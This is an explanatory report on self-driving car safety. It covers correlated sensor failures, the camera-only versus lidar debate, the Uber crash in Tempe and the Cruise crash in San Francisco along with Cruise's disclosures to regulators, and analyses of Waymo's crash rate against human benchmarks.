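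By the paper's most favourable estimate, testing a camera system directly against its safety target would take about 1.5 trillion labelled images. With two independent systems, 52 million would be enough, because each could be tested separately to a much lower standard. A correlation of only 0.01 between them raises the requirement to 37 billion. Proving that the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

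This is a problem for Mobileye, which splits its car's sensing into two subsystems. Mobileye's *AV safety demands true redundancy* claims that the split can reduce the data needed for validation from millions of hours to tens of thousands. That reduction depends on the subsystems being nearly independent. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make the weaker assumption that the rate at which two sensors fail together is at most a fixed multiple of the rate for independent sensors. In the example with 5% shared failures, that multiple is about 50.

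Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that sensors have different weaknesses. Radar works well in bad weather but can make errors around irrelevant metal objects, which hardly affect a camera. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but the researchers say a camera might miss an object while lidar might report one that isn't there.

The difference may be smaller than that. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists rain, snow, airborne dust and dirt on a sensor's cover as problems for cameras, lidar and radar. Fog also shortens lidar's range, so the lidar and the camera may both miss the same pedestrian.

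### Broken parts and parts that aren't good enough

Two international standards deal with these hazards. ISO 26262 covers electrical and electronic parts that malfunction, such as a camera with dead pixels or a lidar with a loose connector. ISO 21448 covers parts that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation, such as an intact camera facing a low sun. Engineers call the second subject "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF).

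Possenti and colleagues place hardware, calibration and software faults under ISO 26262, and weather and dirt under ISO 21448. The two kinds of problem can combine. For example, a worn seal, which is a hardware fault, can let moisture into a lidar in damp weather, and the moisture can scatter the lidar's light.

Learned perception mostly has the problems that ISO 21448 covers. When a neural network mistakes a child for a litter bin, usually nothing has broken. The chip has done every calculation correctly, using the numbers that training produced. Engineers taught the network with examples of children rather than a written definition, and this child didn't look enough like the examples. The networks in Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments were also working as designed when they made errors.

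Hardware failures and a neural network's mistakes need different remedies. Makers can measure how quickly electronic parts wear out, and if one chip dies, an identical spare will probably keep working. But an identical copy of a network is no backup, because both copies give the same wrong answer to the same image. The two Waymos that hit the same towed pickup within minutes of each other were much like two such copies. A company can address a network's weaknesses by training it on more varied examples, adding a different kind of sensor or shrinking the operating domain. The reliability of the result is much harder to estimate than that of electronic parts, because nobody has a complete list of the situations that confuse the network.

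### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar

Tesla's driverless cars rely mainly on cameras, without lidar. Waymo and Mobileye combine cameras with radar and lidar.

In July 2026, Tesla's vice president of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, told investors that the company's cars had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents". He said this showed that one can have "safe, comfortable and affordable autonomy with just cameras", according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. Cost is a large part of the appeal of using only cameras. If Tesla's bet on them pays off, its Cybercab will cost a fraction as much to build as a Waymo, according to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*.

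Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, says extra sensors make a car less safe. "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" he asked in August 2025, in a post quoted by Futurism. He said Tesla had turned off its cars' radars to increase safety.

Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, accepts that people can drive with just their eyes. But he said in 2026 that if a company wants a car to be much safer than people, "weak sensing just leads to a safety curve that flattens out way too early". *More On Robotaxis* (2026), a blog post, reproduces his remarks and describes some of his examples. In a Phoenix dust storm, the camera image showed almost nothing while the lidar picked out a pedestrian at the roadside. Another example involved children chasing dogs across an unlit street. TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving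 systems* also describes a Waymo that drove itself back to a depot after a tree branch blocked a camera. Waymo chose these examples, so they show that sensors other than cameras can help, but not how often.

Lidar also has an advantage with unfamiliar objects. In CarAdvice's *Elon Musk overruled Tesla engineers on removing high-tech radars*, a commentator named Templeton points out that lidar can detect a solid object ahead even if the software doesn't know what it is. Camera software usually has to learn to recognise objects from labelled images. Dirt or a fault can disable a lidar too, so his claim that lidar will never fail to detect a truck is overstated.

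The ten-condition example shows how a safety curve could flatten. Suppose that in 0.05% of conflicts, the camera image contains no trace of the pedestrian. Better software can't detect her from that image, so if the car drives on as normal, there will still be 0.5 crashes per million miles even if everything else works perfectly. A camera-only car could avoid some of these crashes by slowing down or stopping when it can't see, but it first has to detect that its view is poor.

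NHTSA, the US regulator, is investigating whether Tesla's supervised Full Self-Driving fails to detect reduced visibility and warn the driver. It has identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. The investigation began in 2024 and later grew to cover about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. In 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for details of its software updates, including how they related to the nine crashes. The crashes are some evidence that the cameras' limits matter on real roads. But the cars had supervising drivers, and we can't calculate a crash rate without knowing how many miles were driven in such conditions. We also don't know how a car with lidar would have done.

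Tesla's 380,000 miles are weak evidence on the other side. A fleet that had injury crashes at the same rate as human drivers in Phoenix, 1.95 per million miles, would have about an even chance of driving that far without an injury crash. Tesla also decided which incidents were "notable". Its later total of 3.1 million driverless miles is more informative, but very few of those miles were driven in rain.

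Comparing Tesla's crash rate with Waymo's doesn't isolate the effect of the sensors, because the companies' software, experience and driving conditions also differ. For a better test, engineers could take recordings from cars with all three sensors, train one version of the software with the lidar data and another without it, and count the pedestrians each version missed.

Waymo and Mobileye also disagree about how to combine sensors. In a post about its newest cars, Waymo (2026) calls lidar and radar "the necessary redundancy" when a camera's view is limited. But Dolgov says the sensors are "not backups to each other", because the software merges their data into one picture. Whether one sensor can back up another depends on the task. Lidar may detect a pedestrian the camera misses, but it can't tell what colour a traffic light is.

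Mobileye's *True Redundancy* argues that many companies' sensors complement one another but don't serve as backups. Mobileye built one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone, and plans to combine the two systems in its product. If mud covers the camera, the radar and lidar system should still be able to drive. Waymo instead merges data from its sensors, which has the advantage that it can reveal an object each sensor detected only faintly. Neither company's description shows which advantage is greater.

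### Missed objects and needless braking

Musk's question about disagreeing sensors has answers, but each has a drawback. A car that brakes whenever either of two channels reports an obstacle misses fewer real obstacles than one that waits for both to agree, but it also brakes more often for nothing.

In the table's hypothetical example, each channel misses 1 in 1,000 real obstacles and mistakes 1 in 1,000 harmless things, such as steam or plastic bags, for obstacles. All errors are independent. In a million miles, the car meets 1,000 real obstacles and a million harmless things. Every missed obstacle leads to a crash, and another car rear-ends it in 1 of every 500 needless stops.

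| The car brakes if an obstacle is reported by | Missed obstacles | False detections | Rear-end crashes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| its only channel | 1 | 1,000 | 2 |
| either of two channels | 0.001 | 2,000 | 4 |
| both of two channels | 2 | 1 | 0.002 |
| at least two of three channels | 0.003 | 3 | 0.006 |

Adding a second channel and braking when either one detects an obstacle almost eliminates missed obstacles, but total crashes rise from 3 to 4. An engineer might still prefer this design, because a rear-end collision caused by needless braking usually does less harm than hitting a pedestrian. With three channels and a majority vote, both missed obstacles and needless braking become rare. But this depends heavily on the channels failing independently. If a common cause makes two of them miss the same pedestrian, the third can't outvote them. Real software tends to weigh the evidence from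 each sensor rather than count votes, so it can rely less on a camera in the dark.

CarAdvice reports a Washington Post finding that complaints of "phantom braking", in which a car brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there, rose significantly after Tesla disabled the radars in its cars. This casts some doubt on Musk's claim that removing radar made the cars safer, but complaints don't measure how often cars crash, and they may also rise because there are more cars or more publicity.

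Software can also reduce false alarms by waiting until an object has appeared in several readings in a row, but the delay lengthens the stopping distance. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's engineers had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, to avoid reacting to false alarms.

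## How did several safeguards fail together in Tempe and San Francisco?

Uber's one-second wait was one of several weaknesses behind the death in Tempe. The car hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road at about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018. Five years later, in San Francisco, a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, then drove on with her underneath. Both self-driving cars had detected the pedestrian well before hitting her, and investigators found no broken part in either.

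### Tempe, second by second

The Uber car was a Volvo XC90 with an experimental ADS, and an employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The road was dry and lit, with a speed limit of 45 mph. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's records to show how the software classified Herzberg and where it predicted she would go.

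| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---:|---:|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | none in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | unknown object | standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown object | alternates between standing still and along the next lane |
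| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | unknown object | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The car slowed slightly towards the end because it was coming up to a planned right turn.

Radar detected Herzberg from about 107 metres away, well beyond the 28 metres or so the car needed to stop at 7 m/s², the hardest braking Uber allowed. The system then failed to classify her correctly, but that alone needn't have hurt her, since a car should also avoid hitting a bicycle or an unknown object.

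The wrong labels led the software to mispredict where Herzberg would go. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Without those positions it couldn't calculate her speed, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough, the software predicted that she would travel along her lane, as a vehicle or bicycle usually would. It alternated between these two wrong predictions while she walked steadily across the road. Her last few positions, taken together, would have shown that she was heading for the car's lane, even without a correct label.

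The software could predict that a person would cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the planner prepared to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. By 1.2 seconds there was no room to do that, and the software registered an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very sudden increase in braking. In an emergency, the software waited one second before responding while it checked that the hazard was real, unless the operator took over first. It did not warn the operator that this second had begun.

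Uber had designed the software to brake hard when the second was up only if that could still prevent the crash, not merely to make it less severe. Hard braking could no longer prevent the crash, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently, then hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

### One operator behind every safeguard

Uber's design relied on the operator to handle emergencies, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. A camera in the car showed that she looked down 6 seconds before the impact and didn't look up until about 1 second before it. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

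The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause. It calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. But it also blamed Uber for doing little to guard against such lapses, since research consistently finds that people are poor at monitoring automation that seldom fails.

Five months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reports that other companies, including Cruise, used two. Uber's single operator had to both watch the road and record unusual events on a tablet. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely reviewed the video, and when it did, it was usually after someone had reported a problem. In reviews between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy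 and dismissed nine.

The Volvo also came with its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians but switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Uber solved both problems with Volvo's help within nine months of the crash.

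The car had several layers of protection besides its operator, but Uber had weakened each of them on the assumption that the operator would be watching. The unit that ran the tests had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety, so nobody was specifically responsible for assessing the combined effect of these decisions.

### What would have saved Herzberg

Any one of several changes would probably have been enough, such as having an attentive operator or leaving the Volvo's braking on. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its braking system. In 17 of them, the system slowed the car enough for her to walk clear of it, and in the other three the car hit her at under 10 mph.

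Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in a good result. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, tested a standard XC90 on a closed track at the same speed, with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either missed the dummy or slowed a lot before hitting it.

Dropping the one-second wait would probably not have prevented the collision. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the software registered the emergency, and Uber limited how quickly the braking could build up, so reaching full force would have taken more than a second. By a rough calculation, a car that began braking at once under that limit would still have hit her at over 30 mph. With the looser limit that Uber adopted afterwards, it would have hit her at roughly 24 mph, with a little over a third of the energy of the real impact.

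The best software change would have been to keep Herzberg's earlier positions when her label changed, because that would have helped seconds earlier. Uber made this change after the crash and also allowed for pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The simulation is weaker evidence than the Thatcham test because Uber ran it itself, on a crash it already knew in detail.

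Testing could have revealed the fault beforehand. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber used moving dummies to train its operators for this. If engineers had tested the software with the same dummies, with and without a bicycle, and checked the predicted paths, they could have seen the software change its labels and discard the earlier positions.

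Before Herzberg's death, anyone looking only at who hit whom in Uber's crashes would have found little wrong with the software. In the previous 18 months, Uber's cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona suspended the company's permission to test there a week later. In December 2018 Uber resumed testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car and the Volvo's own automatic braking switched on. Two years later it agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer of the technology.

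### San Francisco, before the impact

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light on Market Street. When the light turned green, both drove across the junction. A woman was crossing against the signal in the crosswalk on the far side. She got past the Cruise car's lane but stopped in the Nissan's.

The most detailed account comes from Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired. Cruise (2024) filed it with California's utilities regulator, along with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on how Cruise had dealt with officials. Stanford CIS (2024), a law and technology centre, cautions that Exponent's analysis is heavily redacted and that the firm is known for working with defendants. Exponent found serious errors in its client's software, and those findings are easier to believe than the ones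 that favour Cruise.

The Nissan hit the woman at about 22 mph, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. The Cruise car was traveling at 17.6 mph. It had been tracking her for more than half a minute, and its predicted paths for her and the Nissan showed that they might collide. But its planner checked only whether either of them would enter the Cruise car's own path. It did not account for the effects of a collision in the next lane, and the car then sped up slightly.

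The Nissan carried the woman on its bonnet and roof, then threw her off to the right. She landed in front of the Cruise car 0.78 seconds before it reached her. By then the software was tracking her only intermittently. The car began braking 0.25 seconds before impact and hit her at 18.6 mph.

Exponent concludes that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided her either, because people typically need 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and braking would have taken another second. That reasoning is persuasive for a human driver, but Exponent also says the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. This is hard to reconcile with its own calculation that a brake command 0.78 seconds before the self-driving car hit her would have been early enough. The software had 2.1 seconds between the Nissan's impact and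 that deadline, which is a long time for a computer. So much of the analysis is redacted that outsiders can't check how Exponent reconciled the two claims.

### The manoeuvre that dragged her

Cruise's software chose how to respond to a crash based on what the car had hit and where on the car the impact was. After the more serious kinds of crash, the car made an emergency stop. After others, it moved to the outermost lane and stopped. Pulling over is normally sensible because a car that stops in moving traffic can cause another crash.

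The software located the impact using its tracking from just before the collision. The woman was lying against the front of the car, where the lidars that this system used could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, which called for pulling over instead of an emergency stop.

The car stopped 1.8 seconds after hitting her. It was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place, so the software calculated that it still had to move. Less than a tenth of a second after stopping, the car started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but didn't classify or track them.

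The car finally stopped because its fault monitoring detected the left rear wheel turning at a different speed from the others and treated this as a malfunction. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly told colleagues the next day that this was fortunate, because the car would otherwise have driven up to 100 feet or a full block looking for a place to pull over. The woman was seriously injured but survived, according to Carrier Management (2024).

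Exponent's comparison with a human driver is much less favourable to Cruise here. Exponent says an alert driver would have known that the car had hit something and wouldn't have driven on without finding out what it was.

If the car had identified the impact location correctly, it would have made an emergency stop, and with a correct map it would probably have stayed where it was. A more robust safeguard would be a rule that the car stays put after hitting anything that might be a person until someone confirms that nobody is underneath. Cruise's cars would then have blocked traffic more often, sometimes unnecessarily. The rule wouldn't have prevented the first impact, and nobody has published an estimate of how much of the woman's injury came from the dragging. The California DMV said only that the manoeuvre "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury".

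More safeguards would have helped in Tempe, where the car did almost nothing and any one of several backups could have stopped it, but in San Francisco the safeguard itself caused the harm. A fallback is usually meant to work when the driving software fails, but Cruise's depended on the same tracking that had just lost the woman. This common-cause failure was dangerous because a fallback that moves the car needs to detect what is around and beneath the car at least as well as ordinary driving does.

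The faults also differed in how easily testing could have found them. People often cross roads away from crosswalks, so Uber had many chances to notice its cars' weakness. Cruise's post-crash software ran only after a crash, and the company counted this as its first injury to a pedestrian in more than five million driverless miles. Millions more miles might not have exposed the problem. Engineers would have had to stage crashes, for example by driving into soft dummies lying in different positions and checking where the software located each impact. They would also have needed to check that the car stayed still with a dummy underneath. Exponent didn't review Cruise's wider safety processes, so its report doesn't show whether the company had ever run such tests.

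### What Cruise told officials

A Cruise engineer worked out from the car's data that the car had probably moved with the woman beneath it, and told colleagues at 3:45 the next morning. More than 100 employees knew before the company met with officials that day. Some engineering and safety staff asked whether Cruise should take its fleet off the road until it had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided the evidence didn't justify doing so.

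Cruise's executives were preoccupied with early news reports that blamed their car and left out the Nissan. They showed journalists a video that ended when the Cruise car reached the woman. The company was still telling reporters well into the afternoon that the car had stopped immediately after hitting her, though its senior communications staff knew by then that this was false.

Cruise planned to show regulators a longer video, which included the dragging, and wait for questions. At the meeting with NHTSA, a poor internet connection kept interrupting the video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The staff had expected to be asked about it, and in notes from their preparatory meeting, one of Cruise's lawyers calls the car's second movement the "biggest issue".

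Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon, but its written report the same day left out the dragging. The rules require a description of what happened after a crash. A paralegal who didn't know about the dragging had drafted the report, and the more senior staff who reviewed it didn't add the missing information. A second report a week later also left out the dragging. Cruise included it only in the third report, after GM had become involved.

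Whether Cruise showed the DMV the full video of the crash is still in dispute. DMV officials said they saw only part of the crash and learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise's employees said they had played the full video, and a forensic review couldn't determine which version was shown. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that Cruise had set out to mislead them. The firm's lawyers interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors but none of the officials, so that conclusion rests largely on one side's account. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

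The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise acknowledges in its statement on the findings that this was partly because it had failed to disclose the dragging at the meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise also halted its fleet nationwide, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM’s Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess in Bid to Resume Rides* (2024). Eight days before the suspension, NHTSA had opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars drove cautiously enough around pedestrians, and a recall followed.

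Vogt resigned. Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, as Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports. In December 2024, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis and moved the work into its driver assistance programme.

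## How often do driverless cars crash compared with human drivers?

The crashes in Tempe and San Francisco show how a self-driving car can fail, but not how often. To estimate that, researchers need a complete list of crashes, an accurate count of miles driven, and a fair estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed on the same roads. Waymo is the only American company that publishes enough data for outsiders to attempt the comparison.

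### Waymo's record

Waymo reports that its cars had 0.67 crashes with any injury per million rider-only miles through the end of June 2026, 82% lower than its human benchmark of 3.77. Over those 271.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had about 180 of these crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,020 at the benchmark rate. Crashes that inflated an airbag in any vehicle were also 82% less frequent, at 0.29 per million miles against 1.61.

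Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes in which someone was killed or seriously injured, 95% fewer than the 58 expected from the benchmark for human drivers. Because the count is so small, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, allowing for chance alone. A few cases may also be missing, because Waymo takes the severity from police reports and classes a crash as "unknown" until it obtains one. Waymo doesn't compare deaths separately because its cars haven't driven enough miles.

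The reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. Most of that variation comes from differences in the human benchmark, since Waymo's rate is between 0.52 and 0.86 in all five areas.

The results also vary by type of crash. These are the main types that caused an injury:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
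| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles colliding side to side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash, following an earlier one | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of those expected from human drivers. If we leave them out, Waymo has about 89% fewer injury crashes than expected from human drivers.

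A car has more control over whether it hits the vehicle ahead than over whether it is hit from behind. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), counted two-vehicle crashes of both kinds over about 50 million miles driven by driverless Waymos. The Waymos ran into the back of another car in 2 crashes, a rate 91% lower than that of human drivers. They were hit from behind in 13, a rate 40% lower, though this estimate is uncertain enough that the true difference could be zero.

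Teoh and colleagues also looked at 53 rear-end crashes involving self-driving cars from several companies, some with a human supervisor aboard. The self-driving car ran into the other vehicle in only 3 of them, but the researchers judged it the main or possible main cause in 7, including at least 4 in which it was the car that was hit.

### How Waymo builds the comparison

Waymo's crash counts come from reports it must file under federal rules. According to Espeland's *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (2026), NHTSA's Standing General Order, issued in June 2021, covers automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance. Companies must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. At first, they had to report almost any contact, however slight. Since June 2025, the order has had a minimum damage threshold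 closer to the one for police reports.

NHTSA designed the order mainly to find defects, and the data it collects are a poor source of crash rates. Several companies may report the same crash, so Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 incidents. More importantly, the order doesn't require companies to report how many miles their vehicles drive.

Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police records and official estimates of traffic. The human and Waymo rates both count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, and the average police-reported crash in the United States involves 1.8 vehicles. Police records leave out vehicles that weren't in contact with anything, so Waymo leaves out crashes that one of its cars may have helped cause without contact. This treats both sides alike, but if a Waymo stops oddly and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the crash doesn't count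 against Waymo.

Waymo then adjusts the human benchmark for injury crashes that people never report to the police. Federal researchers estimate that 32% go unreported, so Waymo divides the police-reported rate by 0.68. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The 32% is a national estimate and may be wrong for a particular city. Waymo makes no such correction for serious-injury or airbag crashes, so if some of those go unreported, it understates its reductions for them.

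The next adjustment is for location. Suppose people crash 6 times per million miles downtown and twice per million in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2, or 2.8. If a taxi fleet does 70% of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2, or 4.8. Waymo does this calculation by dividing the map into small squares and weighting each square's human crash rate by the miles Waymo's cars drive there.

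This adjustment matters a great deal in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues calculated human injury-crash rates for four of the same cities without weighting by location or correcting for underreporting. Dividing their rates by 0.68 makes them roughly comparable with Waymo's benchmarks:

| Area | Human rate from police records (Teoh and colleagues) | After correcting for underreporting | Waymo's benchmark |
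|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Phoenix | 1.36 | 2.00 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.75 | 2.57 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.44 | 2.12 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.28 | 1.88 | 6.71 |

The figures for Phoenix and Los Angeles almost match, but Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 3.6 times the other estimate. Some of that gap is justified, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland and quieter surroundings, whereas Waymo has concentrated on the dense city. Still, more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo expects from human drivers come from San Francisco, so its overall result depends heavily on this benchmark. If the San Francisco benchmark were 1.88 instead of 6.71, Waymo's overall reduction would be about 71%. Waymo would still have a large advantage, and 71% is probably too low, because the lower benchmark doesn't account for where the cars drive.

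Finally, the comparison is narrower because it leaves out freeways. Teoh and colleagues found that 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in these areas happened on interstates and freeways.

### The IIHS study

Teoh and colleagues dealt with minor crashes differently. They read the companies' written accounts and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. If no two of the three researchers agreed, all three discussed the case. They judged that 22% of 736 crashes on public roads between July 2021 and the end of 2024 were or might be reportable.

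These judgements are subjective, but they fit other information in the reports, which mentioned police involvement in 16% of the crashes the researchers judged too minor to be reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 68% of those they judged reportable.

Driverless Waymos had 64 reportable or possibly reportable crashes. Their rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68% lower than the human drivers' rate of 4.06, with a confidence interval from 60% to 75%. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

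The study's results for single cities are less certain. Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human rate by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. The San Francisco figure probably understates Waymo's advantage because the comparison is with the wider urban area. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher, but it had only two crashes there in about 555,000 miles. With one fewer, its rate would have been about half the human rate.

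Waymo's cars crashed with cyclists at a 19% higher rate than human drivers did, whereas Waymo's own table shows an 86% reduction. The higher rate comes from only three crashes and, unlike the table, includes crashes without injuries. Companies also had to report even trivial contact with a cyclist, which many human drivers wouldn't report.

The insurers that fund IIHS have no obvious reason to favor Waymo. But the study isn't fully independent, because its mileage and written accounts come from Waymo, and Teoh and Kidd have written a checklist for such studies with Waymo's researchers. It is also a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed. Its main value is that Teoh and Kidd chose the benchmark and decided which crashes to count, and still found a large difference.

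### Insurance claims

Waymo has also worked with Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, to compare its cars with human drivers on liability claims, in which someone seeks payment for damage or injury they blame on a driver. The first study covered 3.8 million miles, and Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property-damage claims and no injury claims. The second covered about 25 million miles, and they had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims.

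The second study also compared Waymo with people driving cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, which tend to have better safety equipment. The reductions hardly changed, at 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries. So old cars in the human benchmark explain very little of Waymo's advantage.

Claims partly reflect blame, since a driver who crashes into a stationary Waymo has little basis for making one. But people can make unfounded claims or not make justified ones, and a large company may handle claims differently from a private driver. Waymo's involvement is another reason for caution, and Waymo says the second study is still under peer review.

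### Crash types and empty cars

Crash reports can be useful even without mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types, instead of the number of crashes per mile, in two sets of data. One is 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024, from every company that filed reports on automated driving systems, and the other is a national sample of police-reported crashes by human drivers. Jang used a large language model to sort the companies' written accounts by crash type.

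Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The share was 23% to 46% as large, depending on how Jang selected the crashes. For single-vehicle crashes, it was 19% to 56% as large. These ratios don't measure whether driverless cars crash less often, because halving every type of crash would leave the ratios unchanged. But they are consistent with Waymo's finding that crashes at intersections and single-vehicle crashes have fallen the most.

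The language model identified the crash type correctly in 74% of the cases that Jang could check. It tended to overcount single-vehicle crashes, so the real difference is probably larger than Jang reports. Jang could not check the turning crashes directly, so that result is less certain.

Jang also estimated how often driverless cars run into the vehicle ahead. The method uses the number of times a car is hit from behind as a rough measure of how much it drives, because a car that drives twice as far should get hit about twice as often. For every 100 times they were hit from behind, driverless cars ran into the vehicle ahead about 12 times, compared with 100 times for human drivers. If driverless cars brake abruptly and get hit more often as a result, this method underestimates how often they run into the vehicle ahead.

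In Jang's study, 28.1% of 167 driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 65.6% of human crashes, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. About 52% of the driverless crashes involved a car with nobody aboard. When the driverless car had a passenger, 43.8% of crashes injured someone, and the gap was 21.8 points. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the 37.5-point gap, which is the study's most useful result for judging Waymo.

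Jang measured how often a crash injures someone, whereas Waymo's rate also depends on how often its cars crash, so it doesn't follow that 42% of Waymo's advantage disappears. If every Waymo had carried a passenger, and its injury crashes had risen in the same proportion as the share of crashes that injured someone in Jang's sample (from 28.1% to 43.8%), its rate would have gone from 0.67 to about 1.04 per million miles, still 72% below the human benchmark. This is only a rough estimate, because passenger trips may differ from empty ones in their routes and hours. Waymo also notes that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard, and its rate of airbag crashes is 82% lower than that of human drivers.

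An empty car is safer partly because it has nobody inside to hurt, but empty miles also add to the driving needed for each ride. David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, quoted in Fortune (2026), argues that we don't yet know whether a robotaxi trip is more likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. If half of Waymo's miles are empty, roughly the proportion in California, each mile with a passenger requires two miles of driving. Doubling Waymo's rate to 1.34 to account for this leaves it 64% below the benchmark. Empty miles alone therefore don't remove Waymo's advantage, but this doesn't fully answer Zipper, because the trips may differ in other ways.

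At Waymo's published crash rates, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every mile of human driving they replaced before injury crashes increased. But if a Waymo ride replaces a walk or a bus journey instead of a car journey, it adds some risk from the first mile. Waymo is therefore wrong to claim that its service could increase the total number of crashes only by increasing traffic by more than 80%.

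### Other objections to Waymo's comparison

Waymo's own employees produce much of the research on its safety, including the peer-reviewed study behind the current crash-type comparison. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles and found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than for human drivers, with a confidence interval from 87% to 99%. It found no crash type in which Waymo did significantly worse than people. Peer reviewers can criticise a method, but they don't audit a company's mileage or crash reports.

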